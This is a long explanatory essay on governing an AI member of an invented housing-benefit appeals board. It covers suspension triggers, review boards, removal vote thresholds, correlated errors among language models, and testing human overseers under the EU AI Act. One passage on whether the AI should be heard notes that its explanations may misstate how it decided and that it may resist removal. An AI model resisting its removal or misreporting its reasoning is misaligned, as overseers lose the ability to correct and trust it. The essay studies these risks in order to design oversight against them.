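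The period over which errors are counted matters as much as the limit. Suppose the AI's true error rate is 4%, which its specification allows. By chance alone, about 18% of monthly samples would still contain more than 10 errors in 200, so a rule based on a single month would suspend an AI that meets its specification about twice a year. The chance of a bad sample in both of two given months is only about 3%. An AI that gets 10% of claims wrong would exceed the limit in both months about 98% of the time. Waiting allows a second month of bad decisions, so the charter might add a higher limit, such as 15%, that leads to suspension after one month.

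The second clause needs no such allowance, because the log shows whether a prohibited vote was cast. The third clause is harder to apply, because only about 20 of the 200 claims sampled each month come from self-employed tenants. Three months of sampling give about 60 such claims, which is enough to expose an error rate of 30% but too few to detect a small disparity reliably. Staff could make small disparities easier to detect by sampling more claims from that group.

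Automatic triggers like these don't depend on anyone having the courage to act. Once the sample exceeds the limit twice, the claims go back to staff even if the department disagrees. But the triggers can be wrong, and the operator can game them. An AI that passes every difficult claim to staff, for example, will look more accurate without having improved. An automatic trigger should therefore lead only to steps that the institution can quickly reverse, such as suspension or a restriction of powers, and a person should decide on removal.

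Some grounds need judgement from the start. Close appeals often have no agreed right answer, so there is no error rate to calculate for the AI's votes. Counting how often it disagrees with the majority would penalise dissent, and an AI that always votes with the majority adds nothing to the panel. A reviewer could instead read a sample of its written reasons and check whether they misstate the law or rely on facts that aren't in the file. Two lawyers may disagree about one case, but they are less likely to disagree about a sample of ten.

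The charter should also state that neither a vote against the city nor the cost of appeals that tenants win is a ground for removal. A useful test, from Cook's case, is whether the stated cause shows unfitness or merely helps the appointer get someone he prefers. If the department says it is removing the AI for inaccuracy, the replacement should have to pass the same accuracy test, and a department that resists this condition probably has another reason for the removal.

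### Designing a review board

A review board is a body separate from the system's operator that investigates faults and recommends or orders removal. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discuss the responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources of a related kind of board, which helps an AI company reduce the risks of its products. A board that judges removals has to settle the same questions, but it has to be stricter about independence because it may have to rule against the people who set it up.

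Disputes over appointments can end a board before it starts work. Google shut down an external advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, following resistance to some of the people it had chosen. The city council, a tenants' association and an ombudsman could share appointments to the appeals board, so that none of them controls a majority. Nobody who had recently worked for the department or the software company could serve. Members would need fixed terms and could be removed only for cause, or the city could remove them instead of the AI. The board would also need a budget that the department can't cut.

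The review board's members need to know housing-benefit law, and at least one must also understand how to test software, though few people know both. Schuett and colleagues warn that a part-time board may not have time to review a company's risk management properly, and suggest that it could commission an outside audit. That is sensible for a city too, as long as the review board chooses the auditor.

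The contract needs to guarantee access to evidence from the start. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend recording, for every action an AI system carries out, the evidence it used, the signs of uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised the action. The review board would need those records, along with the exact model version and the department's instructions. When a complaint arrives, the department and the supplier should have to preserve all of this immediately, before anyone updates the model.

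The board should be able to open cases itself, because a board that relies on referrals from the department will hear only about the faults the department wants to discuss. Britain's Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee, which considers scientific services for the police, can act on its own initiative as well as at the government's request, according to the Home Office's *Police ethics advisory group* terms of reference.

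The hardest choice is whether the reviewing body should be able to act or only advise. Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can accept binding decisions from an outside body, at least about the content on Facebook and Instagram, but those rulings are closer to overriding individual decisions than to removing a system. For the appeals board, the review board could have binding power to suspend the AI but only recommend its removal. The body that appointed the AI would make the final decision, so that somebody remains accountable for the seat. It would have to accept the recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing within, say, 15 working days, which wouldn't prevent it from refusing for bad reasons but would make the refusal public.

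An AI should get less protection from suspension than a person. Cook is staying in office while the courts consider her case. A human official who is wrongly forced out loses something that back pay may not restore, while an AI loses nothing by waiting. The danger is that somebody will suspend the AI the day before an important vote. One safeguard would be to let the department suspend the AI's vote only in an emergency, and to restore the vote after five working days unless the review board confirms the suspension. The review board's own suspension could last 30 days, renewable once with written reasons.

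Cook was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The department and the supplier should get the same, because they may be able to show that the data were wrong or that the complaint rests on a misunderstanding. The tenants who complained should see the response. The board would then publish its reasons, leaving out personal details. Either side could appeal to a tribunal, so tenants could challenge a refusal to remove the AI. An appeal wouldn't automatically reinstate a suspended AI.

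None of this helps if the board is mostly a formality. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that human review can preserve the appearance of oversight even when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority for real oversight.

### Two boards that could only advise

The ethics committee for West Midlands Police, in England, has some of these features. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), it independently advises the chief constable and the commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force. It has a specific remit, which is to advise on whether each project of the force's data laboratory should go ahead or change, and it publishes its minutes and advice.

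Its independence is less complete. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) record that Jonathan Jardine would sit on the committee as the senior representative of the commissioner's office. The commissioner's *Ethics Committee minutes and advice* (2023) show that an assistant chief constable and staff from the data laboratory attended a meeting in May 2023. People who build a system are useful witnesses, but a body deciding whether to remove it should deliberate without them. The committee, now called a panel, has since updated its terms of reference to strengthen its independence. The same update formalised its integration with the commissioner's governance structures, which seems to work against that aim.

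A panel may also be short of time. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Panel Q1 Agenda* (2025) set aside 45 minutes for each of three projects and 15 minutes for recommendations on all three. That could be enough for an early discussion if members had read the papers, but it would be far too little to investigate a disputed fault.

The panel is limited as a model for removal mainly because it can't order anything. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner promises to give its advice "due consideration", but the commissioner and the chief constable make their own decisions. The panel also does much of its work before a system is in use. The commissioner's *Interim meeting minutes* (2025) record that in January 2025 the panel made no formal recommendation on AI safety cameras, because the project had no funding yet, and asked to see it again if the money arrived.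 That is reasonable for a proposal, but a review board has to deal with systems that are already deciding cases.

It is hard to say whether the panel's advice has ever stopped a system. Its work is regarded as pioneering, but nobody had fully assessed its impact until the evaluation that its chair, Marion Oswald, describes in *Bridging the gap*. To find out whether such advice works, a public body could publish each recommendation alongside what the police did about it.

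The AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board at Axon, which makes Tasers, had a similar weakness. It lasted three years. Schuett and colleagues recount that in 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon later set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. To keep its review board from being bypassed, the city in the invented example could make it a charter breach to put the AI to any new use without the board's prior opinion, and automatically suspend that use.

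## How many votes should removal take?

When a review board recommends removing an AI member, the body that appointed the AI still has to decide whether to remove it. If that body has several members, the charter must specify how many must agree. Institutions have set quite different thresholds for removing people.

### Three rules for removing people

Under the *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders of a British company can remove a director before her term ends by an ordinary resolution, regardless of any agreement between her and the company. An ordinary resolution needs a majority of more than 50%, as RWK Goodman's *A company's statutory right to remove a director* (2018) explains. This low threshold protects the owners' control of their company, while the director is entitled to a fair procedure. Removal requires 28 days' special notice, according to LegalVision's *How Do I Appoint or Remove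 a Company Director in the UK?*, and she can speak at the meeting and have a written statement sent to the shareholders. Shareholders can't remove her by written resolution because, according to the official explanatory note on the provision, a meeting ensures her right to be heard.

In Germany, a supervisory board oversees a company's managers. Under section 103 of the Stock Corporation Act, in juris's English translation, shareholders need three quarters of the votes cast to remove a supervisory-board member whom they were free to choose. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025) adds that a company's articles can set a different rule, although the translation mentions only a higher majority. The rule presumably protects the supervisors' independence, since a bare majority of shareholders can't dismiss a member for asking difficult questions. The supervisory board can also decide by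 simple majority to ask a court to remove one of its members, and the court does so if it finds grave cause.

The United States Senate can remove a federal official only after the House of Representatives has impeached, or formally accused, them. Conviction takes two thirds of the senators present (Rybicki and Greene, 2024, *The Impeachment Process in the Senate*). Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 66* (1788) defended this threshold as a "security to innocence". He also thought that letting one chamber accuse and the other judge would guard against persecution by a faction that controlled either one. The guide *House Practice*, in an edition that predates the two trials of Donald Trump, counts 19 impeachments and eight convictions. These counts don't show whether two thirds is the right level, because nobody knows how many of the other 11 officials deserved removal.

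On a body of nine, a simple majority is five votes, two thirds is six and three quarters is seven. The German threshold is a share of votes cast and the American one is a share of senators present, so absences reduce the number of votes needed. If only six of the nine members attended, four votes would be enough for a two-thirds majority. A small body is safer requiring a fixed number of votes.

### The appeals board votes

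Suppose the charter of the invented appeals board leaves the final decision to its nine human members, and the AI takes no part. Each member votes independently, with probability 0.8 of voting to remove a faulty system and 0.2 of voting to remove a sound one. If p is the probability that a member votes to remove the system in question, the chance of at least k votes to remove is the sum, for i from k to 9, of C(9,i) × pⁱ × (1−p)⁹⁻ⁱ, where C(9,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the nine members.

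The last two columns of the table imagine 1,000 such votes, in which 100 of the systems are faulty and 900 are sound.

| Votes needed | Faulty systems removed | Sound systems removed | Missed faults | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 99.97% | 26.2% | Under 1 | 236 |
| 4 of 9 | 99.7% | 8.6% | Under 1 | 77 |
| 5 of 9 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 2 | 18 |
| 6 of 9 | 91.4% | 0.3% | 9 | 3 |
| 7 of 9 | 73.8% | 0.03% | 26 | Under 1 |

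If the two errors are equally bad, requiring six votes is the best rule here, with about 11 errors in 1,000. The best number of votes depends on how much worse one error is than the other and on how common faults are.

A vote to remove is four times as likely if the system is faulty (0.8 against 0.2), and a vote to keep is four times as likely if it is sound. With k votes to remove and 9−k to keep, the odds that the system is faulty are therefore 4²ᵏ⁻⁹ times what they were before the vote. Let π be the chance of a fault before the vote, W the cost of a wrongful removal and M the cost of a missed fault. Removal is the better choice when

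4²ᵏ⁻⁹ > ((1−π)/π) × (W/M).

If the chance of a fault is 10% and a wrongful removal is as bad as a missed fault, the right-hand side is 9. Five votes give 4 on the left and six give 64, so the board needs six. If a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed fault, the right-hand side rises to 90 and the board needs seven votes. If a missed fault is ten times as bad as a wrongful removal, the right-hand side falls to 0.9 and five votes are enough.

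By the time a review board has recommended removal, the chance of a fault is probably well above 10%. If a fault is as likely as not, five votes is the best rule as long as neither removing a sound AI nor keeping a faulty one is more than four times as bad as the other. Six is best if removing a sound AI is between four and 64 times as bad. Seven would be best only if it were more than 64 times as bad, which is hard to believe. These ranges are wide, so whoever drafts the charter needs only a rough idea of how the two errors compare. But the city might use removal to get a more compliant system, which is a reason to prefer six votes to five.

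### When all nine read the same report

The members won't be fully independent, since they sit in the same room and read the same papers. Suppose 30% of the time all nine follow one audit report, which is right 80% of the time. The other 70% of the time they vote independently, as before.

With a six-vote threshold, the chance of removing a sound system is now 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.003, or about 6%, compared with 0.3% when everyone votes independently. Raising the threshold hardly helps. Even requiring unanimity would remove a sound system 6% of the time, because a wrong report produces nine wrong votes, and it would remove only a third of faulty systems.

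In this model, a split vote for removal can be stronger evidence of a fault than a unanimous one. If the system had a 10% chance of being faulty before the vote, a 7–2 vote for removal raises that to about 99%, because the two dissenters show that the members weren't all following the report. A 9–0 vote raises it only to about 38%. Real boards are messier than the model, but a quick unanimous vote after one persuasive presentation is still fairly weak evidence that the system is faulty.

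A second audit would do more to prevent wrongful removals than a higher threshold. If members who follow the audits vote to remove only when two independent reports both find a fault, wrongful removals at a six-vote threshold fall to about 1.4%, but the board catches 83% of faulty systems instead of 88%. A cheaper safeguard is for each member to read a sample of the AI's decisions and write down a provisional vote before seeing any report.

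### Few votes to suspend, more to remove

A single threshold has to serve two purposes, stopping a dangerous system quickly and protecting a sound one from a hasty vote. The charter can separate them by letting a minority of members suspend the AI for 30 days while the review board investigates. The members then vote, and if fewer than six favor removal, the AI returns automatically.

Suspension should probably take four votes rather than three. In the 1,000 votes above, a three-vote rule would suspend nearly all of the faulty systems, but also 236 sound ones. Requiring a fourth vote cuts the wrongful suspensions to 77 and still misses fewer than one faulty system. The case for three is stronger if members know little in the first days. If each member is right only 60% of the time, a three-vote rule catches 97% of faulty systems and a four-vote rule catches 90%. But the three-vote rule would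 also suspend 77% of sound systems, compared with 52% for four, so it makes sense only where suspension does very little harm. That is the case for the board, which can easily sit as nine for a month, but handing 1,000 routine claims a month to staff is more expensive.

The time that suspension gives members to investigate may matter more than either threshold. If the investigation raises each member's accuracy from 80% to 90%, requiring six votes will remove about 99% of faulty systems and almost no sound ones. No threshold does as well when members are right 80% of the time.

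Automatic expiry keeps a minority from using suspension to remove the AI. If four members could renew a suspension indefinitely, they could keep the AI out without six people ever voting against it. One renewal seems enough, as with the review board's own suspensions, and it could require five votes. If the charter instead made a suspended AI lose its seat unless the board voted to bring it back, four members could suspend the AI and then stay away until the deadline passed.

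Some faulty systems will come back, about nine in every 100 with the original 80% accuracy, so the monthly accuracy checks have to continue after the AI returns. The charter should let opponents of the AI vote again only if they have new evidence. If a sound system faced a vote every month, its chance of removal within a year would be about 21% under a five-vote rule and about 4% under a six-vote rule.

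### Should the AI vote, or speak?

The AI should not vote on its own removal. German law has a similar rule for people. Rödl & Partner's *Boycott on the supervisory board* (2025) describes a 2024 case in Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a supervisory board member who stayed away from meetings. A supervisory board needs at least three participants to pass any resolution, so on a board of three, one absentee can block everything. The law firm explains that such a member may not vote on the petition for his own removal and can't stop it by staying away. Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, reports that the court would waive the three-participant requirement in that situation.

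British law is less strict, because a director who owns shares can vote them. A company can also give a director's shares extra weight, say three votes each, which may let the director block their own removal, according to an article on Mondaq.

A recused AI also has to be left out of the count that sets the threshold. If the charter requires two thirds of the board's members and still counts the AI as one of ten, removal takes seven votes instead of six, and the share of faulty systems removed falls from 91% to 74%. The AI's not voting then has the same effect as a vote to stay. A fixed requirement of six human votes prevents this.

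It is harder to decide whether the AI should be heard. A British director has a right to speak, and one reason for such a right is that she may know something the shareholders don't. An AI might also help by pointing to the documents behind a decision that looks wrong. But its explanation may not describe how it reached the decision, and some systems may have incentives to resist removal. The department and the supplier can already answer the complaint, so the AI doesn't need to make a speech. Members could send it written questions through the review board and check its answers against the logs. It should not have private conversations with the people about to vote.

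### Breaking a deadlock

If one of the nine voters is ill, the other eight can tie. The articles of one German company, which CapEdge reproduces, give the chair of the supervisory board the deciding vote, and a tied motion fails if the chair doesn't vote. A casting vote is a poor fit for removal because it gives one person two votes on a question that is meant to need broad agreement. On the appeals board, removal takes six votes, so a four-four tie would leave the AI in place.

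The more awkward deadlock occurs when a board keeps voting five to four for removal, because most members no longer trust the AI but can't remove it. The charter could let five members restrict the AI's powers, for example by barring it from appeals that involve self-employed tenants, and send the disputed evidence back to the review board. The restriction should expire too. Otherwise, five members could strip the AI of one power after another.

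Absences can also keep the board from reaching six votes. German law allows companies to appoint, along with each supervisory-board member, a substitute who takes over if that member leaves early. The appeals board could use substitutes for absences too, so that opponents of removal would have to turn up and vote against it.

### Can several AIs outvote a faulty one?

An institution could also try to make removal less urgent by using several AI systems, so that the sound ones outvote a faulty one until somebody replaces it. Engineers have long used this kind of redundancy, and there are simple rules for how many systems are needed.

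If a trusted program counts the votes and up to f systems may be faulty, 2f+1 systems are enough, because at least f+1 of them are sound and form a majority. Three systems can tolerate one fault, and five can tolerate two.

If there is no trusted counter and the systems have to agree by sending each other messages, more systems are needed. Suppose system A tells B and C whether to grant a claim. B receives "grant" from A, but C reports that A told it "refuse". Either A sent two different messages or C is misreporting, and B can't tell which. With a fourth system, D, the three recipients can compare what A told them and follow the majority. If A is sound, at most one recipient misreports, and the other two outvote it. If A is faulty, the three recipients are sound, so they all see the same three reports and reach the same answer.

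Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement, and tolerating f faults generally takes 3f+1 systems. Digital signatures solve the three-system case, because C could not alter A's message without B noticing. A city would normally have a simple program count the votes, so it would need only three systems to tolerate one fault.

Both rules assume that no more than f systems go wrong at once. If each of three systems makes independent errors on 4% of routine claims, the majority is wrong on about five claims in 1,000, compared with 40 for a single system. If all three go wrong on the same claims, the majority is also wrong on 40, and the city gains no accuracy by paying for the other two systems.

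Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% on the second, compared with about 13% by chance. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A city that buys the three best systems from three suppliers may therefore get less protection than it expects.

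A decision to grant or refuse a benefit claim has only one wrong answer, so it matters whether the systems err on the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap in nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. A panel of k models whose errors have an average correlation of r is worth about k/(1+(k−1)r) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

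The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine members agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Smarter ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with a narrow human majority wasn't clearly wrong. But the correlation was similar in a different task, and it also shows up in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

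These results are a reason not to remove an AI just because the rest of its panel keeps outvoting it. In the Colombian test, the best model must have been right while the majority was wrong on at least 6% of the questions. A rule that treated frequent dissent as a malfunction could have removed that model.

Using one AI to judge another has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues found that when a model marked other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. They also simulated a job market in which each employer invited the top quarter of applicants to interview. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Random, independent rankings would have left out about 0.3%. A tenant who appeals one AI's decision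 to another may therefore have less of a second chance than it seems.

People's errors are correlated too, but apparently less than the models' errors. Kohli estimates that the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. A real board might do worse, because its members would be colleagues who discuss the case together, unlike the annotators. Still, this is some reason to let people vote on removing an AI instead of leaving the decision to a panel of other AIs.

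A shared error may also come from outside the models. If the housing department told three different models to treat a missing payslip as missing income, all three would wrongly vote to refuse self-employed tenants. A more useful panel would combine checks that work differently, such as a language model, a program that applies the benefit rules directly to the tenant's records, and a member of staff who decides when the two disagree. Staff would still need to decide the monthly sample again, because otherwise they would never see cases where the model and the program make the same mistake.

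## Can human overseers notice a fault and stop the system?

Someone has to suspect a fault before anyone calls a vote on removing an AI. Institutions often give the job of spotting faults to a human overseer, who watches what the system does and can step in. Suppose the housing department asks a staff member to oversee the 1,000 routine decisions a month that the AI makes on the invented appeals board. She may catch most of the mistakes or simply approve every decision, and her manager could easily fail to notice which.

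### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to change the system's behaviour or its effects. She must know enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. She must control her own actions, which includes being able to pay attention. And she must want to reduce the risk.

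Each condition can fail for ordinary reasons. She has no power if the stop button is broken, or if she has a right to object but the department ignores objections by default. She may see the AI's decision but not the tenant's file, or see the file without knowing the benefit rules. Sterz and colleagues mention that overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Her mind could also wander around the two-hundredth routine claim. Her intentions may be mixed too, because her employer pays whenever she reverses a refusal.

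### One claim or all of them

Even a good overseer can miss a fault by looking in the wrong place. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between correcting single outputs as they appear, watching how the system behaves over many cases, and enforcing legal and contractual duties.

Reviewing claims one at a time is a poor way to find the fault that affects self-employed tenants. The AI refuses a claim because there is no payslip, and the overseer finds no payslip in the file and approves the refusal. If five people share the work, each sees only about six of the 30 wrongful refusals a month. A table of refusals by occupation would expose the pattern. Gaube and colleagues likewise list fairness between groups as something to monitor across many decisions instead of one by one. But the table doesn't show which refusals were wrong, and by the time somebody reads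 it the tenants may have gone weeks without money. The department therefore needs people both to review individual claims and to monitor refusals by occupation.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which would include the housing AI. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that an amending law postponed the duties for such uses to 2 December 2027.

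Paragraph 1 of the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The supplier can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

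Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What overseers must be able to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | How much understanding is enough |
| (b) | Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on its output | Whether that awareness has to improve their decisions |
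| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | How often they may misread it |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | When they should do so |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Which faults justify stopping it, and what a safe state is |

Point (d) fits a single wrong claim, while point (e) fits a fault that affects every claim. If a benefits system simply stopped, tenants would get no money, so a safe state would require the charter to say who takes over their claims.

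Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate. No other part of Article 14 requires people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it, so the housing AI could keep deciding routine claims alone as long as someone could effectively oversee it.

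The article doesn't define "effectively", and it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch and no limit on her caseload. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved challenge and predicts that testing for compliance will be complex too. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that regulators can see whether a company has assigned and trained an overseer but can't easily see whether she can do the job. A city could therefore have its paperwork in order even if its overseer misses almost every error.

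### How people handle faulty advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. The researchers, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well on these tasks.

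Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't prevent discrimination. Professionals who decided without AI favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. Those using the fair AI didn't favour women, but they still favoured Germans. Those using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one.

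The professionals ignored much of the AI's advice, which makes automation bias an unlikely explanation. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI rated that person two grades higher, and conclude that these overseers were averse to algorithms. It seems that advice can shift the overall pattern of decisions even if people often reject it, because the advice always favors the same direction and the rejections don't specifically correct for that.

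The experiment paid participants for performance and not for fairness, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. It therefore shows what overseers do when they have a realistic reason to tolerate discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A housing official whose department is over budget might do the same for the department. Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

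A University of Washington experiment found much closer agreement with a biased AI. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and the candidates' names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants did this four times, first without AI and then with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, a software vendor's summary, puts the sample at 528 people and describes their choices as an almost perfect copy of the AI's racial bias. The result may differ so much from the European one because equal qualifications gave people little reason to reject the advice. A strong recommendation may therefore matter most in close cases, where a reviewer would also find it hardest to call any single decision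 wrong.

People also use advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive-policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the advice did not increase their trust. Such officers could stop a faulty system when its advice strikes them as wrong, but not when they share its mistake. In another experiment, people who assessed teachers were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or a human expert made the prediction. An overseer who suspects self-employed tenants of hiding income is unlikely to question the AI's refusals.

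There is also plenty of evidence for automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Bauer cites a randomised trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though that figure alone doesn't show whether the AI made the clinicians less accurate overall.

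Oversight helped in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Some of the scores were wrong, and Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of these. This is more encouraging than a laboratory result because the staff were making real decisions in a job they did every day.

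The design of the task also matters. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides by itself. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from the set. For housing claims, staff would decide only when the set contained both "grant" and "refuse". This would save them time, but it would not catch an error the AI makes confidently, such as refusing everyone without a payslip. Green considers another technique promising, in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's. He reports that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

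### Green's objection

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, but most of the evidence suggests that they can't do it reliably.

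If he is right, the promise of an overseer reassures politicians and the public without protecting anyone, and governments adopt systems they would otherwise reject. The overseer also takes the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the technology suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time, yet the department had chosen to use it.

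Green also argues that if a system is safe only when people often overrule it, the government should improve it or stop using it. He finds a similar problem in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. He argues that the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, the court's worries about errors and bias return.

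Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval.

Sterz and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from much of the same research. They call the results mixed, and point to cases where operators caught errors and to progress in understanding why. Green accepts that better design could help somewhat but doubts it could fix the problem. He reasons that checking a prediction is harder than making one, and that institutions usually adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff.

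An overseer who is less accurate than the system overall can still catch its mistakes if she has information that it lacks, such as the fact that self-employed people don't get payslips. Researchers at HIIG, a German internet research institute, similarly argue that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous lending cases, though they give no measurements to support this. Green's criticism covers only human oversight as he defines it, which is a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result. It doesn't apply to a review board, or to staff who decide a monthly sample of cases again.

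Green argues persuasively that human oversight should not be the reason for accepting a system nobody would otherwise trust. If he means that overseers hardly ever help, he is less persuasive, given what happened in Allegheny County. His demand for evidence is sensible either way, and a city can gather some by testing its own overseers.

### Testing the overseer

The most direct test uses seeded errors. Somebody outside the department, such as the review board, adds claims with decisions known to be wrong to the overseer's normal queue and counts how many she catches. She should know that tests happen but not which claims are tests. The errors should resemble those the AI really makes, because an overseer who spots a misspelt name may still miss a wrongful refusal. The department also has to keep the seeded decisions from reaching tenants.

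The test must also count false alarms, since an overseer who rejects every decision catches every error. Suppose the AI gets 40 of 1,000 claims wrong and the overseer catches 24 of those errors (60%). If she also overturns 48 of the 960 correct decisions (5%), the total number of errors rises from 40 to 64. She reduces the total only if she overturns fewer than 24 correct decisions (2.5%).

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A perfect overseer of this AI would override only 4% of its decisions. Someone who overrode the decisions on 40 claims picked at random would have the same rate, but would correct fewer than two mistakes on average. Some of the official guidance that Green reviewed treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding, and a rate near zero is a good reason to run a seeded test. Differences in override rates between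 groups of tenants are a reason to check whether the overseer is biased.

Dividing an overseer's hours by her caseload can show that proper review is impossible. An overseer with 150 working hours a month has nine minutes for each of 1,000 claims. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, she can do 450. A random 450 would contain about 18 of the 40 errors, and she would catch about 11 of those. The department could hire more overseers or accept that most errors will get through, but asking her to read faster would probably lower her catch rate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance on a system, while having to answer to others reduces it. The department could run seeded tests at several caseloads and set her workload limit at the point where her catch rate starts to fall.

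Some systems may be too fast for any such limit. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that when many AI agents interact, the demand for oversight can outgrow people's capacity to intervene. An institution that uses such a system would need automatic limits on what the system can do before a person has checked its actions.

An overseer who catches errors may still fail to stop the system, so the department could also run a drill on a copy of the AI. It would show the overseer a growing number of faulty refusals, then record how many she sees before she raises the alarm and how long the copy keeps deciding claims after that. The drill should cover every power the AI holds, because the Australian pause at first left one out.

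### What 30 out of 50 means

Suppose the overseer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%. With so few errors, luck could have moved the result a good deal. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.6 ± 0.136,

or roughly 46% to 74%.

The review board could conclude that she probably misses at least a quarter of errors like these, and it could reject a claim by the department that she catches 90%. It couldn't tell whether she catches more than half. If she does as well on real errors as on seeded ones, she misses about 16 of the AI's 40 monthly mistakes, though it could be anywhere from 10 to 22. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 370 seeded errors, or more than seven months of testing at 50 a month.

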